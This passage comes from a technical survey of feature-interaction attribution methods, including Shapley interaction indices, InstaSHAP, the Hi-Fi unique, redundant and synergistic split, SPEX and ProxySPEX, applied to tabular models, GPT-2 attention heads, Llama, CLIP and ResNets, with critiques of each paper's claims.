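Bordt and von Luxburg also compared how much interaction different models contain by averaging the order of each model's interaction terms, weighted by their absolute size. An additive model has an average of 1 by construction. Nearest-neighbor classifiers had very high averages but tended to be less accurate than the additive models. On the more complex datasets, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the additive one. A model with a high average can still be understandable, since one can explain a nearest-neighbor prediction by showing the neighbors.

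The extreme case is an eight-dimensional checkerboard, which outputs 0 on squares of one color and 1 on the others. If the inputs are uniform and each side has an even number of squares, the expected output stays at ½ until all eight features are known. The game therefore has a single interaction term of ½ or −½ among all eight features, and no explanation below order eight is exact. SHAP divides that term into eight scores of 1/16 or −1/16.

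High-order interactions are also hard to estimate. Using up to a million samples to estimate the expected outputs, Bordt and von Luxburg could precisely measure the interaction in a three-dimensional checkerboard. They could reliably detect the interaction in a seven-dimensional checkerboard, but a precise estimate would have needed far too many samples. The term for seven features combines 128 worths, each with its own sampling error. With too few samples, the estimates also included lower-order effects that the function doesn't have.

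Estimation error probably also explains part of an earlier result. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) tested five explanation methods on 2,000 synthetic models. Every method's error grew with the number of features and with the number and order of the interactions, and SHAP did best. But the test compared only the total for each group of interacting features. If a model multiplied x2 by x3, SHAP's scores for x2 and x3 only had to add up to the right amount. Exact interventional Shapley values always add up correctly, by efficiency, so SHAP's growing error can't come from how it splits interactions.

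### Training an additive model to produce the scores

Enouen and Liu turn the link between SHAP and additive models into a fast way of computing scores. Their method, InstaSHAP, trains one additive model for all inputs to

minimize the average of (v_x(S) − Σ φ_T(x_T))²

Here v_x is the conditional game at input x, and the sum runs over groups T of at most k features inside S. The average is over inputs and over coalitions S drawn with KernelSHAP's probabilities. After training, a single pass through the model gives φ_T for every group, and dividing each φ_T equally among the features in T gives the Shapley values.

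Each function φ_T in InstaSHAP takes only the features in T as input, whereas the functions in FastSHAP, an earlier method, take the whole input. This restriction made InstaSHAP more accurate than FastSHAP on synthetic data with ten features, but it causes errors when the model has interactions above order k. At order one, for example, InstaSHAP approximates the score x2·x3 from the last example with a function of x2 alone, and if the inputs are independent with mean zero, the best such function is 0 everywhere. At order two, it can recover the product exactly.

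Enouen and Liu's experiments show how much additive models lose on real data:

| Task | Measure | Black box | Single features | With interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly bike rentals | error as a share of variance | 6.6% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| Type of tree cover | accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species, from photos | accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |
| Bird family, from photos | accuracy | 81.8% | 53.7% | 66.8% |

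On the first two tasks, additive models with a few interactions did slightly better than the neural network, so there was little reason to explain a black box. Enouen and Liu attribute the interaction in the tree data to redundancy, because soil type and altitude are correlated. But an additive model can fit an additive relationship no matter how correlated its inputs are, so correlation alone can't explain the gap in accuracy, and the relationship itself probably isn't additive.

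For the photos, the features were image patches, and the last column shows results with interactions allowed within three-by-three blocks of patches. Two-by-two blocks did almost as well, with 45.8% and 66.3%. Enouen and Liu suggest that the network relies on interactions between distant patches or among many patches, though a better additive architecture might also narrow the gap.

### A good fit that misses one coalition

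An R² near 1 means the scores fit well on average across coalitions, but users may care about a particular coalition. In the game with 11 workers, Faith-Shap's order-two scores have an R² of 0.84, but they predict a worth of 0.95 for a single worker, whose true worth is 0.

The error for a single combination can be larger even when R² is higher. Suppose an engineer has tuned ten settings, and each tuned value adds 1 point of accuracy over the default, except in one combination. If the engineer switches five particular settings to their tuned values and leaves the other five at their defaults, training becomes unstable and the whole gain disappears. The Shapley values are 0.996 for those five settings and 1.004 for the others, and R² is 0.999. An engineer who adopted only those five would expect a gain of 4.98 points from the Shapley values and get none.

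Reporting the largest miss next to R² would reveal this combination, but only if the analyst has computed its worth. A random sample of 100 coalitions would have about a one-in-ten chance of including the combination.

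## A three-way parity rule: what pair scores still miss

The parity of three bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model computes it from three independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. As with the eight-dimensional checkerboard, the expected output stays at ½ until every feature is known, then becomes 0 or 1. At the input (1, 1, 1) the output is 1, so the only nonzero interaction term is the three-way one, which is ½. Shapley values split this equally, so each feature scores 1/6, although no single feature or pair reveals anything about the output on its own.

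The interaction indices from the tuning example place this term differently, depending on the largest groups they score:

| Index | Order | Each feature | Each pair | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 2 | 1/6 | 1/4 | no score |
| n-Shapley values, Faith-Shap | 2 | −1/12 | 1/4 | no score |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | no score |
| n-Shapley values, Faith-Shap, Shapley-Taylor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

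At order two, every pair gets a positive score, even though knowing two bits leaves the expected output at ½. At order three, the pairs correctly get 0 and the triple gets the whole effect, but someone who looked only at the pairs would see no interaction.

The signs are also hard to interpret. Users often read a positive pair score as synergy (the features contribute more together than apart) and a negative one as redundancy (the features overlap). At inputs with a parity of 0, the interaction term is −½ and every number in the table changes sign. Reading the signs this way would make the same three bits synergistic at half of the inputs and redundant at the other half.

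Shapley residuals do register the interaction. All the Fourier coefficients have the same size, so the squared scaled residual of each feature is

1 − (1 + ½ + ½ + ⅓)/4 = 5/12

and the scaled residual is 0.65. Since the features' residuals always sum to zero, each pair's residual is nonzero too, and the full set's is zero. That zero becomes informative if the data has a fourth feature that the model ignores. The set {x1, x2, x3} still has a residual of zero, which now shows that x4 plays no part in the interaction.

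Kumar and colleagues made a related point about Shapley-Taylor scores. When pairs are below the top order, two features that interact only when a third is present can have a pair score of zero, even though their residuals are nonzero.

### A theorem about pair scores

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) builds a theorem on the parity example. It divides the indices into "faithful" ones, which return zero for every pair, and "projective" ones, which return ¼ or −¼. The paper argues that the pair scores hide what the features do in both cases.

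The theorem lists Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap as faithful indices that return zero "at order two". If that means indices computed only up to order two, the table above contradicts it, since Shapley-Taylor gives 1/6 and Faith-Shap gives 1/4. Both return zero for pairs only when computed up to order three or higher. The proof assumes that a pair's score depends only on the pair's own interaction term, which is true below an index's top order but not at it. The theorem does make this distinction for n-Shapley values, counting the order-two version as projective and higher orders as faithful. The other two indices need the same distinction. At order three, the effect appears as the triple's score in all three indices.

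Aghilar and colleagues claim in their introduction that no scalar index can jointly represent unique, redundant and synergistic effects. In a remark on the theorem, they describe the result more narrowly, as an exact failure on three-bit parity and not a universal impossibility result. They expect the same problem in any game whose interaction terms below order three are all zero, and write that other games require a separate analysis. Most of the models in earlier sections fall outside this class because they have single-feature or pair terms.

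### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts

As an alternative, Aghilar and colleagues give each feature three numbers. They start from the model's loss, its average error against the true answer when random values replace the unknown features. A feature's gain is the fall in loss when it joins a coalition. The three parts are:

- Unique: the smallest gain over all coalitions.
- Redundant: the gain from joining first, minus the smallest gain.
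- Synergistic: the largest gain, minus the gain from joining first.

A feature's parts add up to its largest gain. For parity, a random bit makes the output wrong half the time, so the loss is ½ until all three bits are known and then falls to 0. Each feature's gain is ½ if it is added last and 0 otherwise, so its parts are 0, 0 and ½ at every input.

The length of a residual can't make this distinction, as two of the models with scores of (1, 1, 1) showed. The table compares parity with a model that returns a single bit, which appears in the data as three identical copies. In the conditional game, the first copy to become known determines the output and the other two add nothing. The results are for an output of 1, and the loss for the copies is also computed conditionally.

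| | Parity | Three copies of one bit |
|---|---|---|
| Worth with 0, 1, 2 and 3 features known | ½, ½, ½, 1 | ½, 1, 1, 1 |
| Score of each feature | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Scaled residual | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Standard deviation over joining orders | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Shapley interaction index of each pair | 1/4 | −1/4 |
| Unique, redundant and synergistic parts | 0, 0, ½ | 0, ½, 0 |

Parity depends on every feature, whereas any one of the copies is enough. The pair scores separate the two columns, but their signs switch when the output is 0. Computing the index on the reduction in loss instead of the output prevents this, giving ¼ for parity and −¼ for the copies at every input. Some of the new method's advantage therefore comes from measuring loss rather than from reporting three numbers.

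With only two features, the split contains no more information about their interaction than a signed score does. Each feature has just two gains, one from joining first and one from joining second, so its redundant and synergistic parts can't both be positive. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026) prove this in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI* for a version that measures information instead of loss, where the two parts are the positive and negative parts of a single number.

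This method can hide redundancy and synergy that cancel. Suppose two sources and a target all contain the same random bit. Each source also contains a second, independent bit, and the target contains the parity of those two. The shared bit is redundant and the parity bit is synergistic, but the method reports neither and counts all of each source's information as unique. With three or more sources, a source's redundant and synergistic parts can both be positive. In most of the families of random distributions that Van Santen and colleagues tested, both parts were sizable for between 11% and 67% of the sources.

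The three parts also depend only on a feature's smallest, largest and first gains. If a feature gains 0 when it joins first and 1 whenever at least one of nine others is already known, its parts are 0, 0 and 1. A feature that gains 1 only when all nine others are known has the same parts, as does a feature that needs just one particular partner. The parts are the same even though the first feature gains 1 with nearly every combination of the others and the second with only one.

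Finding the extremes can also be difficult. Van Santen and colleagues show that, for parity, an exhaustive search finds 1 bit of synergy for each feature. A greedy search that adds one partner at a time finds none, because no single partner makes a difference.

### Tests on synthetic data, GPT-2 and chest X-rays

Aghilar and colleagues first tested their estimator, Stochastic Hi-Fi, on small neural networks trained on synthetic data, including three-bit parity with a fourth, irrelevant bit. They report that it recovers up to 411 times more signal than pair scores. To calculate this figure, they add the sizes of a unique, a synergistic and a redundant part, then divide by the size of a pair score.

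For the Shapley interaction index, this ratio is ½ divided by ¼, or 2, in the exact parity game, but the reported figure is 411. The researchers may have averaged the pair scores over inputs, so that values of ¼ and −¼ nearly canceled. Either way, a large ratio reflects a small pair score and doesn't show that the other three numbers were correct.

A second dataset is better evidence, because the researchers knew the role of each of its eight features. The estimated unique parts correlated with the true roles at 0.98, and the pairwise synergies at 0.91. The redundancy estimates were much less accurate, at 0.19 for single features and 0.26 for pairs. These two figures appear only in the appendix, not in the main results table. The method may miss redundancy in the data because it fills in unknown features as the interventional game does.

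The next test used GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of their names. The correct continuation is the other name. The players were ten attention heads, components that move information between words. To remove a head from a coalition, the researchers replaced its output with its average output. With only ten heads, they could evaluate all 1,024 coalitions.

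| Head | Known role | Gain from joining first | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | copies the name to the output | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.01 | 1.02 |
| 9.9 | copies the name to the output | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 4.11 | attends to the previous word | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| 9.6 | copies the name to the output | 0.15 | −1.21 | 1.37 | 0.04 |

The first three heads do nothing useful alone but help in some coalitions, and Aghilar and colleagues conclude that testing one head at a time misses them. Their test restores one head while the other nine are still disabled. Disabling one head in the intact circuit could give a different result. In the parity rule, for example, adding one bit to an empty coalition has no effect, but removing one bit from the full coalition eliminates the entire effect.

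The result for head 9.6 shows a problem with the definition of redundancy. The head's redundant part, 1.37, is about nine times its gain from joining first, because adding it to one coalition makes the loss worse by 1.21 and the formula counts that harm as redundancy. In the information version of the method, gains can't be negative, so a source's redundant part never exceeds what it provides alone.

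In Aghilar and colleagues' analysis of ten heads, pairs with the same role had more synergy than redundancy on average. Pairs of name-copying heads averaged 0.27 for synergy and 0.17 for redundancy, and pairs of heads that suppress the repeated name averaged 0.20 and 0.04. Yet Aghilar and colleagues write that the results confirmed their expectation that such heads would be mainly redundant. When they extended the analysis to 26 heads, redundancy was slightly larger than synergy in both groups. Whether a pair is classified as mainly synergistic or mainly redundant can therefore depend on which other heads the analyst includes. In both analyses, heads that suppress the repeated name had strong synergy with "induction" heads, which detect repeated patterns.

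The last test used 880 chest X-rays with the location of the disease marked. The researchers divided each image into 196 patches and compared their method with standard heat maps. In the deletion test, they removed the patches that each method ranked highest and tracked how quickly the classifier's output fell. A lower score means a faster fall.

| Method | Highest-ranked point inside the marked area | Deletion score (lower is better) |
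|---|---|---|
| Stochastic Hi-Fi | 29% | 0.269 |
| GradCAM | 27% | 0.332 |
| Integrated Gradients | 34% | 0.294 |
| Vanilla Gradient | 43% | 0.315 |
| Random map | 3% | 0.309 |

The new method had the best deletion score, but its improvement over GradCAM is less impressive because a random map also beat GradCAM. Both tests require a single ranking of the patches, so they don't check whether the method identified synergy and redundancy correctly, which was the reason for having three numbers.

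### An earlier split of SHAP values

Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues (2021) had already proposed a three-way split in *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations*. They collect each feature's SHAP values over a dataset into one vector, and each pair's interaction scores into another. The synergy of x1 with x2 is the squared correlation between x1's vector and the pair's vector, computed without subtracting the averages. After removing the synergistic part from both features, they measure redundancy by how closely the remaining vectors line up. Independence is the remainder, so the three shares add up to 100%.

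They tested this on a model with five features:

sin(2π·x1) · sin(2π·(x2 + x3)/2) + x4 + x5

where x3 is a copy of x2. The split found x2 and x3 fully redundant, x1 fully synergistic with each of them, and x4 and x5 independent of everything.

Parity is harder for the method of Ittner and colleagues, which scores interactions with half of the Shapley interaction index. Over all eight inputs, each feature's SHAP value is 1/6 or −1/6, and each pair's interaction score is ⅛ or −⅛ with the same sign. The SHAP and interaction vectors are therefore perfectly correlated, which would give every pair a synergy of 100%. But the published procedure first removes from the interaction vector anything that lines up with the features' main effects. For parity this removes everything, and the synergy becomes zero divided by zero. Software that treated this result as zero would report 100% redundancy, because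 the three SHAP vectors are identical. The method also squares the correlation, which discards its sign, so in the conditional game three copies of one bit give the same results as parity, with or without the removal step.

### Scores with a direction

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, measure how much one feature changes another's score. To explain the score of x1, they keep x1 available and recompute its score for every subset of the other features. These scores form a new game, and the Shapley value of x2 in that game is the influence of x2 on x1. The individual effect of x1 is its score when no other features are available. This effect plus the influences of all the other features equals the original score of x1.

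For parity, x1 has an individual effect of 0 and each of the other two bits has an influence of 1/12 on it, for a total of 1/6. For three copies of one bit, the individual effect is ½ and each influence is −1/6, which also gives a total of 1/6. These numbers distinguish parity from the copies, but for parity they still divide a three-way effect between two partners, even though neither partner changes the score of x1 without the other.

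With Shapley values, the influence of x1 on x2 always equals that of x2 on x1. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the two add up to the pair's order-two Shapley-Taylor score, so the direction adds no information. Direction can matter with other attribution methods. For the model x1 + x1·x2², a method that multiplies each input by the model's gradient gives x1·x2² for the influence of x2 on x1, and twice that for the influence of x1 on x2. Shapley values give ½·x1·x2² in both directions for the same model, so the asymmetry depends on the method as well as the model.

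They applied the idea to the language model Gemma 3, using a method that traces the model's output back to the words of the prompt. In one prompt, the word "embolism" made "pulmonary" more important, while removing "pulmonary" would have made "embolism" more important. They describe this part of their work as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts.

A test on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave stronger evidence. The test used a grid of four labeled images and measured how much of each explanation linked an object's name to the correct image. An attention map scored 25%, no better than chance, while its directional version scored 90%. The attention map gives each part of the image only one number, so it can't link different words to different images. Two existing methods that do score pairs reached 79% and 86%, so the directional version improved on them by only 11 and 4 percentage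 points.

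## Language models: estimating the loss with many features

Computing the residual exactly requires the worth of every coalition. Kumar and colleagues put the practical limit at 20 to 30 features, which form between a million and a billion coalitions. If one run of the model takes a tenth of a second, 20 features take 29 hours and 30 take more than three years. A prompt for a language model can have hundreds or thousands of tokens (words and pieces of words). Kumar and colleagues left approximation to future work, but the Fourier formula for the scaled residual can be used to estimate it from a sample of coalitions.

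### Estimating a residual from random coalitions

The formula for feature i is

(scaled residual)² = 1 − (Σ β_T² / |T|) / (Σ β_T²)

where both sums run over the coalitions T that contain i. Write a(S) for i's marginal contribution to a coalition S of the other features. When i joins, every Fourier term that contains i flips sign, so

a(S) = −2 · Σ β_T · χ_{T without i}(S)

The average of a(S)² over all coalitions is therefore 4·Σ β_T², four times the denominator. To estimate the numerator, the analyst draws pairs of related coalitions:

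1. Draw a number r uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Draw a coalition S by tossing a fair coin for each of the other features.
3. Make a second coalition S′. Each feature keeps its state from S with probability r, and otherwise gets a new coin toss.
4. Multiply a(S) by a(S′).

For a fixed r, a Fourier term with k members has the same sign in S and S′ often enough that the product of its two values averages r^k. Products of two different terms average zero. The average of a(S)·a(S′) is therefore 4·Σ β_T²·r^(|T|−1), and averaging over r turns r^(|T|−1) into 1/|T|. This gives

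(scaled residual)² = 1 − (average of a(S)·a(S′)) / (average of a(S)²)

We can check this on x2 in the model x1 + 2·x2·x3, where x2 contributes 2 if x3 is present and 0 otherwise. Its average squared contribution is 2. The product of two contributions is 4 if x3 is in both coalitions and 0 otherwise. The probability that x3 is in both is (1 + r)/4, which averages 3/8, so the average product is 3/2. This gives 1 − (3/2)/2 = 0.25, the square of the 0.5 found earlier.

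Each draw takes four model runs, however many features there are. If the analyst averages the squared contributions over both coalitions, the standard error in this example is about 0.05 with 100 draws and about 0.015 with 1,000. To cover all n features, the analyst can reuse the two coalitions and change one feature at a time, which takes 2n + 2 runs per draw.

This derivation is untested on large models, where the noise could be much worse. Suppose a word changes the output only when ten particular other words are present. It then contributes to one coalition in 1,024, and there is about a one-in-six chance that 1,000 draws contain no contribution, which would make the estimate zero divided by zero. Errors in the worths also make the residual look too large, because they inflate the squares but largely cancel in the products. A feature that always contributes 1, measured with independent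 errors that have a standard deviation of 1, would appear to have a squared scaled residual of ½.

The estimate also weights all coalitions equally, as the residual does. With 1,000 words, nearly all the weight therefore falls on coalitions that contain about half of them. An analyst who prefers the Shapley weights can instead estimate the standard deviation from sampled joining orders, as in Jansma's climate example.

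### Finding the largest terms

A residual doesn't show which other words a word interacts with. Testing every group of words could identify them, but 1,000 words form about 166 million groups of three. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids this search by assuming that only a few Fourier terms are large and that each of these involves few features.

The method first runs the model on 256 masking patterns. A Fourier transform of the outputs gives 256 sums, each of which adds up the coefficients of a different set of coalitions. If a sum contains only one large coefficient, it gives that coefficient's size but not its coalition. To find the coalition, the method flips the state of a chosen group of features in all 256 patterns and runs the model again. The coefficient changes sign if its coalition contains an odd number of the flipped features. The method repeats this with different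 groups and uses an error-correcting code to identify the coalition from the resulting string of signs. It then subtracts the coefficient from the other sums and looks for more.

For inputs with 974 to 1,992 features, SPEX uses 56 versions of the 256 patterns and does this for three sets of patterns, for a total of 43,008 runs. For a short input with 11 features, it uses 16,128 runs, which is more than the 2,048 needed to run the model on every coalition.

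Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on a classifier of movie reviews and on a small Llama model that answered questions about texts. For the questions, the worth of a coalition was how likely the model was to produce its original answer. They measured R² on 10,000 random masks per input, with equal weights on all coalitions:

| Task | Features | R² of Banzhaf values | R² of SPEX | R² of SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
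| Movie reviews | 8–15 words | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Movie reviews | 128–255 words | 0.63 | 0.82 | −3.94 |
| Movie reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.59 | 0.71 | −17.31 |
| Questions that combine facts from several articles | 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.87 | −1.09 |
| Questions that combine facts from several articles | 64–127 sentences | 0.53 | 0.63 | −0.31 |
| Questions that require counting or arithmetic | 512–1,023 words | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.23 |

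Banzhaf values give the best additive fit under equal weights, so 1 − R² for that fit estimates the loss for the whole game. For the longest reviews this loss is 41%, which includes interactions and any error in estimating the values. SPEX reduces it to 29%, a modest improvement that still leaves much of the variation unexplained.

The negative values for SHAP are weaker evidence than they look. SHAP's additive game has to match the model's output for the empty input and the full one, but the test uses inputs with about half the words masked. Suppose an input has 1,000 words and the model's output is the square of the fraction present. Each word's Shapley value is 0.001, so the additive game predicts 0.5 for a half-masked input, where the true output is 0.25. Outputs for random masks have a standard deviation of only 0.016, so this error makes R² about −250. Subtracting 0.25 from every prediction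 would raise R² above 0.999. In this example, the scores describe each word's effect on a half-masked input almost perfectly, and only the constant is wrong.

### Fitting trees to the masked outputs

*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of runs by assuming that large terms come in hierarchies, so if the term for three words is large, the terms for pairs of those words tend to be large too. The method runs the model on random masks, trains boosted decision trees to predict the outputs, and reads the Fourier terms off the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the trees' accuracy. For n words, the method uses between 2 and 8 times n·log₂(n) runs, which is 4,096 to 16,384 for 256 words. It needed about a tenth as many runs as SPEX for equally good explanations, and its R² was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of a lasso fitted to single features.

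To test for hierarchy, Butler and colleagues removed one feature at a time from each of the largest terms and checked whether the smaller term was also among the largest. It was in more than 80% of cases, for a review classifier and an image-captioning task. A high score doesn't mean that lower-order effects explain the higher-order ones. The three-bit parity rule would score 100% because its Fourier terms are all equally large, although its only interaction is among all three bits. The admissions rule has a Fourier term for the pair but none for gender or department alone. Trees did poorly on synthetic functions like this, so the method may miss the interactions that Shapley values also hide.

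Both methods estimate β_T, so an analyst can put the estimates into the residual formula and get a scaled residual for every feature without running the model again. If the terms missing from the estimates are mostly interactions, these residuals will be too small.

In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also fit boosted trees but compute interaction indices directly from the leaves. This takes polynomial time, whereas Butler and colleagues' use of Fourier terms can take time exponential in the depth of the trees. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues can then correct for the trees' errors by estimating the interactions in the difference between the true worths and the trees' predictions.

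The correction also adds noise. For interactions among up to k of n features, the bound on its variance grows like n^(k−1) divided by the number of sampled coalitions. With 100 features and the same number of samples, the bound is about 100 times as large for triples as for pairs. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 players.

Across 54 datasets, some with more than 1,000 features, their method had a lower error than ProxySPEX, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the tabular models were boosted trees, which favors a method based on trees, but the advantage also held for transformers and other kinds of model. On CLIP, with 60 to 72 players and 1,000 to 100,000 runs, the method without the correction gave better explanations than ProxySPEX in about a tenth of the computing time. These tests measure how accurately the method estimates interactions,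 not how much single-feature scores leave out.

### Idioms, syntax and a trolley

Singhvi and colleagues asked whether interactions between tokens follow the structure of language. They studied GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in missing tokens, on Wikipedia sentences cut to 50 tokens. They scored each pair of tokens with the four-run comparison described earlier, replacing removed tokens with the padding token. The results here come from the 2024 version of this work, which they published in final form as *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2025).

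Distance had the largest effect on interaction strength. Interactions weakened steadily with the distance between the two tokens and with the pair's distance from the predicted token, so Singhvi and colleagues compared pairs at equal distances. In BERT, tokens in the same idiom or other fixed expression interacted more than average at all distances, most clearly when the model was predicting a nearby token. In GPT-2, they interacted more than average only at longer distances.

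They also counted the grammatical links separating the two tokens in each pair. Every statistically significant correlation between this count and interaction strength was negative, so tokens separated by fewer links tended to interact more, especially in BERT. They showed only the significant correlations, some of which could be due to chance. But chance should produce both positive and negative correlations, so the consistent sign is good evidence of a real pattern.

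The results are harder to interpret for tokens that are pieces of the same word. These pieces depend on each other for their meaning as much as the words of an idiom do, but in English, German and Turkish they interacted *less* than other neighboring tokens. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that the model can predict a missing piece from its context. This explanation works only if the model uses the rest of the sentence. If it used the other pieces of the word, the pieces would be redundant, like copies of the same bit, and would interact strongly.

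Kang and colleagues give examples of larger groups. In "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX finds the double negative, while scores for single words show "never" and "fails" as two separate positive words. In one text of 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

They also gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading *away* from the five people. When asked whether it was true that you should not pull the lever, the model answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found that the two occurrences of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", pushed the model toward this wrong answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original problem. This is plausible, though an interaction among four words can't show where the model learned its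 answer.

### Parts of a network as players

The players can also be training examples or components of a model. AIhub's *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (2026) points out that the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of either. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to both. For the training examples, they treated 50,000 images as the players and used the results of 300,000 networks that other researchers had already trained on random halves of the images. Near-duplicate images were redundant, as expected.

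For components, they used 96 attention heads from three neighboring layers of Llama 3.1 8B, far too many for the exhaustive calculation that Aghilar and colleagues did with ten heads of GPT-2. Butler and colleagues measured the worth of a set of heads by the model's accuracy on 120 history questions with the other heads switched off. Testing 5,000 random sets took about two and a half hours. They then used the estimated interactions to decide which heads to remove, and the reduced model answered more new questions correctly than one reduced with a lasso. With only 111 new questions, small differences could be due to chance. Interactions, particularly between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers.

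In *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), the players are features learned by a second model, called a crosscoder. It describes a network's activity at many layers with one shared set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. The paper starts from the idea that understanding a network should let someone prove a bound on its error with less computation than running it on every input. A proof that handles features one at a time introduces an error wherever several of them act on the same neuron. The paper uses this error to measure interaction, counting the input to each neuron from every feature except the strongest.

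This can overstate how much the features interact. If two features push a neuron up by 2 and 1 and its output is 3, their effects add up exactly, but the measure still counts the 1 as interaction.

In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature supplied 30% of the total input to a neuron on average. Penalizing interactions while training the crosscoder raised this share to 60%, and the crosscoder still described the network almost as accurately. In the middle layer, one penalized crosscoder kept 63% of its performance when only the strongest feature at each neuron remained, compared with 10% for an ordinary one. Stronger penalties made the full description worse. The language model was the same throughout, so the amount of interaction depends on both the network and the features the analyst uses to describe it.

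Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers small enough for an exact calculation in *Do ResNets Route?*. Each block in a residual network adds a correction to a signal that otherwise passes through largely unchanged, so one can switch off the correction and keep the signal. ResNet-18 has eight such blocks and ResNet-34 has sixteen, which gives 256 and 65,536 coalitions. The researchers computed every interaction term and summed the squared terms of each order. The totals peaked at order five in ResNet-18 and order ten in ResNet-34. Yan and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mainly on interactions among many blocks.

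Random worths would give nearly the same peaks. An interaction term of order k adds and subtracts 2^k worths, so with random worths its average square is proportional to 2^k. There are C(n, k) terms of that order, so their squares add up to an amount proportional to C(n, k)·2^k, which is largest at orders five and six for eight players and at order eleven for sixteen. Small errors in the worths can also grow large in interaction terms but stay small in Fourier terms, which is why Kang and colleagues search for Fourier terms instead. Random worths would not explain Yan and colleagues' other main finding, that the largest interactions differed systematically between images the network assigned to different classes.

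### What masked prompts can show

A prompt with half its words replaced by a placeholder is unlike anything a user would write, so a good fit to the model's outputs on such prompts may not show how it handles normal ones. Fewer than one in a billion random masks keep 60% or more of 1,000 words, so a test on 10,000 masks almost certainly includes no lightly edited prompt. A set of scores could reach an R² of 1 in that test and still be wrong about what happens when a user deletes one word. A poor fit might mean that the model combines words in complicated ways, or that it responds erratically to broken text.

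The choice of placeholder also matters, because each one defines a different game. Kang and colleagues used the unknown-word token, while Singhvi and colleagues used the padding token, even for BERT, which was trained with a special mask token. The same problem arises inside a network, where switching off half the attention heads can produce activity that the later layers never received in training.

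Kang et al. and Butler et al. also tested inputs closer to normal ones, masking only the few features that each method ranked as most influential. On long inputs, masking the features that SPEX chose changed the output more than masking those chosen by single-feature methods. With fewer runs, SPEX often did worse than the lasso, but ProxySPEX still did better than the lasso. These tests show that the methods find words that matter in a nearly complete prompt, but not that they correctly describe how the words combine.

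To check whether a method recovers the rules a model uses, researchers need a model whose rules they know. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) trained models until they perfectly classified strings from artificial grammars, then tested whether the interactions found by different methods matched the grammatical rules. Some methods recovered the rules only under specific configurations. Masking can therefore reveal what a model computes, but a good fit by itself doesn't show that the analyst has chosen a configuration that works.

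In a real language model, the analyst can at least test a finding on an ordinary prompt. Kang and colleagues did this with a small Llama model that answered their trolley question correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX indicated that many words in the story's last sentence, which warns that pulling the lever may cause physical strain, pushed the model toward the wrong answer. The sentence should have made the right answer easier, but deleting it raised the accuracy to 20.8%. The shortened story is still normal text with no placeholders, so the improvement confirms that the sentence lowered the model's accuracy. It doesn't confirm the particular interactions SPEX found among the words.
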